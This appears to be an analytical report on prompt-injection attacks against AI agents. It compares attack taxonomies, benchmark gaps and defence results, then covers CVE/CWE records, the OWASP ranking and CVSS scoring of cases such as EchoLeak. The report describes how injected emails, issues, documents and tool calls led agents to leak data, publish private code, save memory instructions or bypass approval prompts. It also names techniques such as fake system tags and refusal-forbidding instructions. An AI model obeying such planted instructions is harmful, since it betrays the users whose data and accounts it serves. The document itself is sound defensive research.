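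The taxonomy is meant to provide a common vocabulary for attacks that combine injection with older exploits, based on the belief that neither web-security tools nor AI filters could handle the combination alone. Some ordinary attacks don't fit its categories. A plain sentence in an email fits none of the named modalities, and a single leak that doesn't spread fits neither kind of propagation. The modality category also mixes two different properties, since "image" describes how the attacker stored the instruction and "code" describes what the attacker wants the model to produce.

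The seven-component model, which McHugh published alone in August 2026, divides the attack itself into parts. Five components describe the attack text: a carrier (the innocent-looking material around the instruction), concealment, a context-break that signals the end of the trusted task, privilege escalation, and a payload that lists the attacker's objectives in order. The other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe the attack's surroundings. Many attacks lack several of these components.

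McHugh wants analysts to be able to recognise the same attack when it is worded differently. Requests to show the current customer's details, pull the active account record or dump the customer's row all target the same tool, so they get the same label. He cites a study in which GPT-5 detected 78.0% of jailbreaks when its prompt included a taxonomy of techniques, up from 65.9% without one. He acknowledges that this result supports structured labels in general but doesn't validate his seven fields.

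PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis released in October 2026, sets aside delivery, the attacker's goal and the method the attacker used to find the text. What remains is construction, meaning how the attacker built the text. They start from a simplified account in which a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, each based on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any of these parts while still making the same request, which gives six classes:

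- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or adding a step to the user's task.
- **Structural spoofing** changes the apparent source, with fake system tags or invented tool results.
- **Obfuscation** makes the text harder to inspect, by encoding or translating it.
- **Social engineering** supplies a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority.
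- **Scenario framing** changes the situation, with a role to play or a fictional world.
- **Output coercion** dictates the form of the response, for instance by forbidding a refusal.

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They are applied to spans, each the shortest stretch of text that changes one part, so a single attack can belong to several classes. To check for missing classes, Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in at least one of their classes and set aside the other 709 as concerning something other than construction, such as delivery. They found no category that required a seventh class. However, the same two people decided which categories concerned construction and where each one went, which weakens the check.

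Chang and colleagues take the opposite approach in their taxonomy of November 2026. Seven of the ten authors work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, and Chang did the research as an intern there. They classify the complete input to a session: the injected instruction, the task the user authorised, and the system, including its tools and trust policy. A property qualifies as a dimension only if no other dimension already expresses it and changing it affects which defences apply, what those defences must observe, or what they assume. Nine properties met these conditions, and each has two values.

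| Dimension | Values | What an annotator needs besides the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | The system's trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several that complement each other | Nothing |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | What the user's view displays |
| Interpretability | Readable or in need of decoding | The reviewer's languages and training |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Nothing |
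| Agent state | Unchanged or modified | What the agent keeps between tasks |
| Topic | Off-topic or on-topic | The user's task |
| Intended effect | Tool selection or content only | The user's task and the available tools |
| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | The user's task |

Conditional injections show why the second requirement matters. Some defences test incoming text by giving the agent a substitute task and checking whether it misbehaves. If an invoice contains an instruction to leak data only when the user asks to pay, a test with a different task won't trigger it, and the invoice will pass.

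### Three cases under the four schemes

The table below applies each scheme to EchoLeak, the GitHub MCP attack and the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. An asterisk marks labels that a scheme's authors published. The other labels are based on the authors' definitions and public accounts of the attacks, and another annotator might reasonably choose differently.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | GitHub MCP | Copilot memory |
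|---|---|---|---|
| Channel and action | Email; leaks data in an image address | Public issue; reads private code and publishes it | Document; saves an instruction to memory |
| McHugh and colleagues: three dimensions | Indirect, in a document; plain text; no propagation | Indirect, from a connected service; plain text; no propagation | Indirect, in a document; plain text; alters the system's instructions |
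| McHugh: seven components | Indirect, by email; persists in the mailbox; capability abuse; extracts secrets; returns them in an image request* | Indirect, in a tool result; no persistence; capability abuse; reads and publishes code; returns it in a pull request | Indirect, in a document; persists in memory; capability abuse and alignment bypass; return channel depends on the saved instruction |
| Damianakis and Psounis: six classes | Instruction manipulation and social engineering* | Instruction manipulation and social engineering | Instruction manipulation, possibly others |
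| Chang and colleagues: nine dimensions | Untrusted, one payload, visible, readable, unconditional, state unchanged, content only; topic and original task depend on the employee's question | Untrusted, one payload, visible, readable, unconditional, state unchanged, on-topic, tool selection, task preserved* | Untrusted, one payload, visible, readable, conditional, state modified, off-topic, content only, task preserved* |

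Both schemes that record delivery classify all three attacks as indirect, and all three sources count as untrusted. The schemes' other classifications are less consistent. PIAtlas puts EchoLeak and the GitHub attack in the same two classes because each combined a request with a pretext. Those classes don't show what leaked or how.

McHugh classifies EchoLeak as persistent because the email stays in the mailbox. Under Chang and colleagues' definition, the agent's state is unchanged because Copilot saved nothing. Both labels are useful, but to different people. McHugh's shows an investigator that the email has to be deleted, while Chang and colleagues' shows that Copilot's memory does not need cleaning.

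McHugh also lists "structural separators" among EchoLeak's features, while Damianakis and Psounis found no structural spoofing in it. Both can be correct, because PIAtlas requires structural spoofing to imitate a trusted source, and headings that merely divide an email into topics don't do that.

Chang and colleagues label the Copilot memory attack content-only. This is more puzzling, because saving a memory looks like an extra action, which would make the attack tool-selection manipulation. But their instructions to annotators exclude actions whose sole purpose is to change the agent's state, presumably because another dimension already covers them. A reader who saw only the main definition would probably mislabel the attack.

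The same attack saved the instruction only after the user replied, and the three 2026 schemes classify this delay differently. Chang and colleagues call it conditional, PIAtlas treats conditional triggers as instruction manipulation, and McHugh lists delayed tool calls under alignment bypass.

Several of these labels depend on facts that the attack text doesn't contain. The GitHub issue counts as untrusted only because of how the system treats issues, and it is on-topic only because the user had asked the agent to deal with them. PIAtlas avoids this problem but requires the exact wording of the attack, which discoverers don't always release. Damianakis and Psounis note that one researcher withheld the text of an attack on Claude, so they could classify only what his account described.

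### How often annotators agree

Chang and colleagues had four OpenAI models label 1,049 test cases and compared the results with human labels. Fixed rules determined the labels for fragmentation and interpretability, so agreement on those was automatic. Topic was harder to label because it depends on how broadly an annotator reads the user's task. The researchers treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as separate topics, but a travel company might group them together.

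In one disputed case, the user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the injected instruction was to send the attacker money with a note naming the user's music streaming service. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the injection "on-topic" because it altered a payment, but the human label was "off-topic" because leaking a subscription has nothing to do with the bill.

In another case, the instruction was to transfer as much money as possible. Luna labelled it content-only on the grounds that only the recipient and amount were new. The human label was tool selection, possibly because the agent would first need to look up the balance. The choice of label can affect how people judge a defence that checks only the names and order of tool calls.

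For PIAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates, and Damianakis labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes. They chose the same complete set of classes for 87.3% of the templates, but the same set of techniques for only 56%. The findings about classes are therefore much more reliable than those about individual techniques. With only one human annotator, though, the comparison can't show whether two people would agree. McHugh reports no agreement test for his model, and he expects analysts to differ on where one objective ends and the next begins.

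### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and the test sets from the DualView, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo studies. Most of the attacks are visible, readable and unconditional, come in one piece, and do not change the agent's state. The other values of these dimensions appear mainly in benchmarks that researchers built to study them.

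A defence might handle hidden instructions and conditional instructions separately but fail on an instruction that is both. The researchers therefore counted pairs of values. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and two values in each dimension give four combinations per pair:

C(9, 2) × 2² = 36 × 4 = 144

Nineteen of the 144 combinations (13.2%) appeared in no benchmark. Most of these gaps were among the 36 combinations that pair two less common values, of which 15 (41.7%) were missing, compared with four of the other 108.

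These figures overstate coverage for any one defence, because a combination counts as covered if it appears in a single benchmark, and few developers test on all nine. Covering pairs is also easier than covering complete combinations, of which the nine dimensions allow 512. However, nobody knows how often attackers use the missing combinations, so 13.2% is not an estimate of untested risk.

The number of attacks in a benchmark is a poor measure of its variety. Chang and colleagues could annotate all of LLMail-Inject as four scenarios, because each scenario fixes the attacker's goal and the intended effect.

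Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks have gaps in their user tasks as well as in their attacks. In most benchmarks, the user's request specifies the whole task. Real agents often have to read something before they know what to do, such as a configuration file or a condition that decides between two steps. A defence that ignores outside text does well on the first kind of task and fails on the second, so the benchmarks make it look more useful than it is.

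Wang and colleagues' benchmark, AgentPI, has five kinds of task that depend on outside content, with matching attacks. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that restricted the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent couldn't do complex work. They also found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to produce the attack text, while evaluations of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

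### Forty office tasks with rewritten attacks

Chang and colleagues' experiment with 40 AgentDojo office tasks also tested defences. They wanted to see whether filling some of the gaps in the benchmarks would change the results. GPT-5.6-Terra rewrote the attacks, and an automated annotator accepted 35 of the new cases at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted the original attacks but not all the rewritten ones.

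Luna ran both sets of cases without a defence and with each of four:

- CaMeL, in which a model plans the tool calls without seeing outside content.
- MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares its behaviour in the two runs.
- A detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text.
- PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to find injected instructions and delete them before the agent reads the text.

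Besides the attack success rate, the researchers measured utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task. They scored the two separately because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run, or neither.

No original attack succeeded in any configuration. For the 40 rewritten cases, the table also gives the results with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B:

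| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6-Luna | Attacks that succeeded, Llama | User tasks completed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (17.5%) | 10 (25%) | 14 (35%) |
| CaMeL | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) | 10 (25%) |
| MELON | 8 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 14 (35%) |
| DeBERTa | 3 (7.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| PromptArmor | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5%) | 14 (35%) |

Defences that stop the same number of attacks can differ in utility, the share of users' tasks the agent still completes. DeBERTa and PromptArmor each let three attacks through with Luna, but the agent completed 40% of the tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL let only one attack through, but the agent completed just 27.5% of the tasks. Attack success rate alone doesn't capture this difference, since an agent that refused every request would have a rate of 0%.

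MELON's result fits the weakness of substitute tasks, but the experiment can't confirm that this was the cause because the rewriting also changed the topic and the intended effect. The rewritten attacks also succeeded 17.5% of the time against Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. That figure isn't directly comparable with the results for the added defences because Meta SecAlign-70B replaced Luna in that test.

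Each of the 40 cases is worth 2.5 percentage points. MELON differs from no defence by one case, and CaMeL differs from PromptArmor by two. A standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 9% to 32% for seven successes in 40 cases, and from below 1% to 13% for one success. Even zero successes on the original cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The researchers ran each case only once, although sampling can change a model's output between runs, and all the cases came from one suite.

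The results are therefore too thin to rank the defences. They better support the narrower claim that the original cases made the undefended agents look safer than they were. With the rewritten cases, the attack success rate without a defence rose on all three base models, from 0% to 17.5% on Luna, from 5% to 25% on Llama, and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini. Since a rewritten case could also have a different user task or test of success, Chang and colleagues treat these increases as descriptive and don't attribute them to the changed labels alone.

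### PICorpus and what attackers try

The evidence behind PIAtlas comes from PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets containing a total of 868,374 records and removed exact duplicates, which made up almost half. The sources are still unevenly represented, with the Gandalf and Mosscap datasets from the company Lakera supplying about half of the collection and LLMail-Inject another third. Some of the contest submissions weren't attacks.

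The 8,663 labelled templates are a more balanced selection. They include all 4,663 from 13 benchmarks and a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject. The benchmark templates are fixed, whereas the contest's participants could adapt to the defences. The table shows the share of templates in each class:

| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
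| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks undersample the classes that people turn to against a live defence. Four commonly used agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, each cover only two to four of the six classes, and none contains scenario framing. A good score on one of these benchmarks is evidence only about the classes it covers.

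The conclusion holds better for obfuscation and structural spoofing than for social engineering. One benchmark, Agent Security Bench, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains no social engineering or obfuscation. Without it, social engineering would appear in roughly 52% of the benchmark templates, based on the paper's counts. Correcting the model's labels with Damianakis's own lowers the contest's figure to 59%, so little of that gap remains. Obfuscation would still appear in only about 9% of the benchmark templates, against a corrected 63% in the contest, and structural spoofing in 32% against 76%.

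The contest's figures also show which attacks people tried rather than which ones worked, and the sample over-represents submissions that triggered the email tool. The contest used only one kind of application, so attackers of a coding agent might favour other techniques.

A larger collection of attacks can be worse for training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study that ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest attack hijacked the PISmith-trained version in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained version in 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons.

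The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts working attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding a new technique. This test was also small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. Still, its results are consistent with the view of Chang and colleagues and of Damianakis and Psounis that the number of attacks is a poor measure of a test.

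### The case against labels based on delivery

Damianakis and Psounis leave the delivery channel out of their taxonomy because an attacker can change the channel and keep the wording. The same instruction could arrive in an email or a tool description, and a scheme based on channels would count these as two different attacks. They regard MCP servers and memory as new channels for familiar constructions. This is right for a filter that only reads text, because the words are equally suspicious wherever they come from.

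Damianakis and Psounis's own survey of incidents is evidence against relying on construction alone. They labelled 13 attacks disclosed between 2024 and 2026, and instruction manipulation appeared in all 13, so that label can't help anyone tell the attacks apart. Leaving aside documented variants, structural spoofing appeared in five and each of the other classes in one or two. They acknowledge that in many of these incidents the decisive trick was in the delivery. In a takeover of Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, the text was a plain instruction that the attackers had hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit.

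Changing the channel can also make an attack more difficult, since it is harder to get a skill file installed than to send an email. The channel determines who can attack and often where a vendor can intervene. An attacker can also keep the channel and change the construction, as contestants in LLMail-Inject did when a detector caught them.

Construction labels are only useful if software or people can recognise a familiar construction in new words. To test this, Damianakis and Psounis converted the benchmark templates into points in a mathematical space and had software group nearby points without seeing the labels. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a group in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% for random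 pairs. The groups reflected each benchmark's writing style more than the construction, so a filter that looks for resemblance to known attacks could easily miss a known technique when a new author writes it.

From the channel and action, the company with the invoice assistant can work out who could cause an unrequested payment, what it might lose and whether to require approval. To check a vendor's claim that its filter stops 99% of malicious emails, the company would also need to know how the test emails were constructed, whether any contained instructions designed to take effect only after a payment request, and how many legitimate invoices the assistant could still process.

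## Official identifiers, rankings and severity ratings

A company deciding what to patch usually works from the CWE weakness type, the CVE number, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). These labels are older than the research taxonomies that describe prompt injection attacks.

### From a report to a record

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a package of ready-made tools for agents. One of them runs commands on the host computer and normally asks a person for consent first. An injected instruction could make the model set a parameter that turned the question off. The public record of this flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page of a public vulnerability database, came together in about a day:

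1. Amazon reserved the number CVE-2026-18733 on 3 August 2026. It could do so because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may issue numbers, usually for its own products.
2. Less than two hours later Amazon published the record, with a short description, the affected versions, the weakness type CWE-1427 and two scores: 8.8 under version 3.1 of CVSS and 7.5 under version 4.0.
3. The next day CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment. It knew of no exploitation and thought the attack hard to automate, but rated the technical impact as total.

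Other databases then copy the record, and the US National Vulnerability Database may add its own score. Amazon chose the weakness type and both scores for its own product. When a vendor doesn't issue identifiers, someone else makes those choices, as the security company Tenable did for the coding tool Windsurf.

### CWE-1427 and indirect delivery

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in June 2024. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the catalogue, released it on 19 November 2024. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". Like David C, MITRE places the fault in the product. It uses "prompt injection" to name the attack, which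 may also exploit other weaknesses.

MITRE's main example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by a request for a pirate poem and gets the poem. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, but this works only for input with a strict format.

The other example is a joke-telling bot with a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE tells the developer to add instructions against revealing the token, and considers the risk "significantly mitigated" once they are there. It then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether. That second fix should come first, because it is the only one that works when the model fails to follow its instructions.

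The entry is ambiguous about indirect injection. In the short definition, MITRE contrasts the user with the developer, which suggests direct injection, but in the longer description it counts retrieved documents and other outside sources as potentially malicious. In its advice on using the number, MITRE warns that a different CWE might be needed when the main concern is third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Someone reporting a malicious email could justify using either this CWE or a different one.

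Organisations often use CWE-1427 for indirect injection. Eight of the ten newest records on the *CWE-1427* page of vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability data, involve text that an outsider or another user plants for an agent to read. The planted text appears in web pages, GitHub issues, emails and MCP tool descriptions. One of the eight is a flaw in Eclipse Theia, separate from the prompt-template case.

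### About twenty records

GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and vuln.today listed 17 in late November. The two sites hold different records, so the later count can be lower. The ten newest entries on vuln.today omit a July GitLab flaw that GCVE includes, and seven of the ten are newer than anything in GCVE's October list. GCVE may also count some flaws twice because it draws on more than one source. The true total is probably somewhat above 20.

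One of vuln.today's entries under CWE-1427, the prompt injection category, almost certainly doesn't belong there. CVE-2026-106020 concerns a Johnson Controls installer that can load an attacker's file in place of the legitimate one, and its description involves no language model. This kind of flaw belongs under CWE-427, which covers uncontrolled search paths, so someone probably typed an extra 1. The only evidence for a typo is the description and the similar number, but it is hard to think of another reason for the label.

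The records vary in how well they answer the two questions about channel and action:

| Record | Delivery channel | Resulting action | CVSS score (version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Not given | Leaks a private issue | 6.4 (3.1) |
| Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 | File name | Not given | 4.6 (4.0) |
| Millie chatbot, CVE-2026-4399 | User's message | Answers outside its permitted topics | 8.7 (4.0) |
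| GitLab, CVE-2026-15077 | Material in an AI code review | Reveals information from other projects | 4.3 (3.1) |
| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-18733 | "A crafted prompt" | Runs commands | 8.8 (3.1), 7.5 (4.0) |
| OpenHuman, CVE-2026-54142 | Email, Slack or Notion | Sends messages, edits content or discloses data | 8.7 (3.1) |

GitLab reserved the identifier for the oldest of these flaws in April 2024, before CWE-1427 existed, and published the record in February 2025. GCVE's copy describes the flaw in one sentence and links to two fuller accounts that require permission to open, so readers without access can learn what leaked but not how the instruction was delivered.

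The Windsurf record, by contrast, describes the delivery channel but not the resulting action. A file name could contain an instruction, which the tool added to the user's prompt and the model followed. If a stranger supplied the file, the injection is direct by its position in the user's prompt but indirect because the attacker is not the user.

OpenHuman, a personal assistant program, had an approval screen that treated any tool call made outside a chat as already authorised. Its background agents read new emails and messages every 20 minutes by default, so an attacker only had to write to the victim, who would never see a request for approval.

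The severity scores are harder to defend than the descriptions. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gave 8.7 to a flaw that let users trick Millie, a customer chatbot, into answering forbidden questions, partly at the operator's expense. Under the same version of CVSS, Amazon gave 7.5 to a flaw that let attackers run arbitrary commands on someone's computer. Few people choosing between the two would patch the chatbot first. INCIBE got its score by rating the loss of confidentiality as high and assuming that the attack needed no special conditions or help from another user.

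CISA's entries can also be inconsistent. The agency gave two Salesforce flaws that allow code injection a score of 6.5, with low damage to confidentiality and integrity, but rated the technical impact of both as total.

Several of the best-known cases aren't listed under CWE-1427. GitHub Copilot's settings flaw, CVE-2025-53773, is classified as CWE-77, the broader command injection entry of which CWE-1427 is a subtype. The hotel-search flaw in Semantic Kernel has the code injection label mentioned earlier, which fits the repair test. A search for CWE-1427 alone misses both, so the twenty-odd records it returns omit some known prompt injection flaws.

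### How NIST, ATLAS and OWASP divide the subject

CWE classifies faults in products. Three other public schemes, which companies use to plan tests and write policies, classify attacks or risks.

The US standards agency NIST published AI 100-2 E2025, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in March 2025. For generative AI, it separates direct prompting attacks, by the system's main user, from indirect prompt injection, by someone who controls material the system reads. Jailbreaking falls under direct prompting. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by whether the attacker aims to disrupt the service, corrupt its output (an integrity violation), obtain private information or misuse the model. This is close to a classification by channel and action, but the categories are much coarser. For example, an unauthorised payment and a false invoice total would both count as integrity violations.

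MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, arranged by what each contributes to an attack. It lists prompt injection, with direct and indirect forms, and jailbreaking as separate techniques. Data theft through an agent's tools comes later in an attack and has its own entry. An analyst therefore records the GitHub MCP attack as a series of techniques, much as *The Promptware Kill Chain* would.

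OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks, as LLM01:2026. The entry covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that the input can come from a tool or from long-term memory, and need not be visible or readable to people. The definition still includes jailbreaks.

Damianakis and Psounis find that the three schemes share little apart from the split between direct and indirect injection. Each scheme defines that split differently, so a company can't use a lookup table to convert its NIST labels into OWASP ones and has to re-examine each incident instead.

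### OWASP's ranking and the missing incidents

OWASP (2026) released its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares it with the previous edition:

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
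| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described this as testing the community's expertise against real incidents.

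On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that teams work hard to defend against injection, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a defence effect and concludes that the public count understates the risk.

In the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest, defences caught about seven emails that would otherwise have succeeded for every one they let through. Counting only successes would therefore have missed most of the cases where the model followed the injected instructions.

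But a low count is not proof that defences caused it. Attackers might not be trying often, or the databases might list the flaws under other names. The second possibility is serious for this corpus because vulnerability databases often file an injection by its consequence, as with Semantic Kernel. OWASP's categories overlap in the same way. EchoLeak began with prompt injection, used an automatically loaded image, which falls under improper output handling, and ended with sensitive information disclosure. An analyst who has to choose one category could reasonably pick any of the three.

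OWASP's evidence does not support Invicti's claim that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of private data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks second and, according to Invicti, the incident data for it match the vote. If defences hide one risk, the claim needs to explain why they don't hide the other.

The weights alone also do not clearly explain why injection stays in first place. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of the ranks, with injection first in the vote and eleventh on incidents (the best rank outside the top ten), injection would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure, if it came second on both, would average 2 and take first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something finer than ranks, such as scores with a large margin in the vote, or made an allowance for the defence effect. If it made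 that allowance, the ranking would already assume the defence effect and could not be evidence for it.

First place could still be justified, because a company can have good reason to worry about an attack that rarely appears in public databases, particularly if its agents can make payments. The ranking is best read as a record of what practitioners fear, adjusted slightly for what people report.

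### When a vendor counts an injection as a vulnerability

Microsoft publishes a table that its security staff use to rate reports about AI systems. For prompt injection it has three outcomes:

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user | None | Critical |
| The same | Some, such as a click | Important |
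| Influence the model's output | Not considered | Content-related issue |

EchoLeak fits the top row, and SearchLeak fits the second because the victim had to open a link. The rows are guidelines, and Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out.

Microsoft treats a false invoice total as only a content-related issue, which it assesses separately under its responsible AI principles. Its earlier position was stricter. In August 2023, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* set a higher severity for manipulated responses that are shown to other users or affect decisions about them. That would have covered an employee who approves a bill because the assistant misreported it. The later table keeps a similar test for poisoned training data but not for prompt injection.

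Microsoft also ruled in 2023 that the ability to insert text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. A manipulated response that only the attacker sees is out of scope. Under the later table, extracting a system prompt is also out of scope. The Millie chatbot's flaw was rated 8.7, but much of it would not have qualified for a severity rating under these rules.

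Other companies' reward programmes similarly distinguish attacks that harm someone else. Google's programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak a victim's data, and directs jailbreaks and other content problems to the feedback forms in its products. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent, but the attack must work at least half the time. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty addressed a different problem, universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety training across many subjects.

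OpenAI's threshold spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do real damage. If an email hijacks an assistant in one run out of five and an attacker sends it to ten people, the chance of at least one success is 89%, assuming the runs are independent.

### Working out EchoLeak's score

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS 3.1 and gave most of the metrics the same values.

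CVSS first measures how easy the attack is. It multiplies four weights, which OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* also uses:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector, which is 0.85 for an attack over a network. AC is attack complexity, 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. PR is the privileges the attacker needs, 0.85 for none. UI is user interaction, 0.85 if nobody has to help and 0.62 if someone does. EchoLeak got the highest value every time:

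8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) is 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. CVSS combines them as

D = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Microsoft and the database agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high and that availability was unaffected. Microsoft added a low loss of integrity. It also judged that the scope had changed, meaning that the damage reached beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw's security. A changed scope brings in a different formula:

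- **Microsoft:** D = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657. The impact is 7.52(D − 0.029) − 3.25(D − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72, and the score is 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89), which rounds up to 9.3.
- **The database:** D = 0.56. The impact is 6.42 × D = 3.60, and the score is 3.60 + 3.89, which rounds up to 7.5.

Changing one answer at a time shows how much depends on each judgment:

| Rating of EchoLeak | Score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's | 9.3 |
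| Microsoft's, with no loss of integrity | 8.6 |
| Microsoft's, with scope unchanged | 8.2 |
| Microsoft's, with user interaction required | 8.2 |
| Microsoft's, with high attack complexity | 7.5 |
| The database's | 7.5 |

Microsoft's scope rating is better supported, since a flaw in Copilot exposed files and messages that other services were responsible for protecting. The database's integrity rating is at least as well supported as Microsoft's, because EchoLeak altered Copilot's answer but none of the victim's stored data.

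Whether an attack requires user interaction is less clear than the term "zero-click" suggests. Copilot retrieved the malicious email only when an employee asked a question that matched it. But the employee was using the product normally and didn't choose the email, so Microsoft's rating of no user interaction is reasonable. By contrast, for a flaw in the trading agent Vibe-Trading, vuln.today counts asking the agent to handle a malicious document as user interaction. The difference is whether the user chose the material, which is hard to judge when an employee asks for a summary of everything that arrived that morning.

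### Attacks that work only sometimes

A model's unpredictability should be reflected in the attack complexity part of the score, which covers conditions outside the attacker's control, including the model's random sampling. But attack complexity can only be "low" or "high", so an assessor who chooses "high" for an attack that fails occasionally must also choose it for one that fails 99 times in 100. The choice changes EchoLeak's score by almost two points.

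A low success rate may not protect anyone for long. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, 300 independent emails give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a filter that catches one email will probably catch its copies, and 300 strange emails may attract attention. So the practical risk depends on p, how easily the attacker can try again, and whether anyone notices the failures.

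The success rate can also change without a change to the application's code, because a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. CVSS base scores, however, are supposed to stay constant over time. MITRE tells developers to repeat each test several times and to test again whenever they change the model. Windsurf's record lists the model, SWE-1, as well as the editor version. Most other records in the sample list only the product.

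The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, not how often an attack succeeds. vuln.today lists EPSS scores of 1% or less for its ten newest CWE-1427 records. An attack that works every time could still have a low score if attackers are unlikely to use it.

OWASP began its own scoring system partly because CVSS does not account for models that behave unpredictably and change through retraining. The version online in August 2025 adds nine AI-specific ratings, each from 0 for no known vulnerability to 1 for a severe one. They include the model's robustness, ethical implications and the quality of governance. The system multiplies the nine ratings together, then by up to 1.5 for a complex model.

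Multiplying the ratings is a poor choice because nine middling ratings of 0.5 produce 0.002, and a single 0 reduces the whole AI-specific part to 0. An application that leaked private email to any stranger who asked could get a zero because it had excellent governance. The system also requires so many judgments about ethics and society that two assessors would probably disagree more than Microsoft and the database did over EchoLeak.

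A simpler remedy would be to keep the CVSS score as it is and report the test results beside it. A result such as "succeeded in 12 of 20 runs", with the model's name and the date, would be more useful to a company than a rating of high or low attack complexity. The company could also repeat the same 20 tests after the next update.
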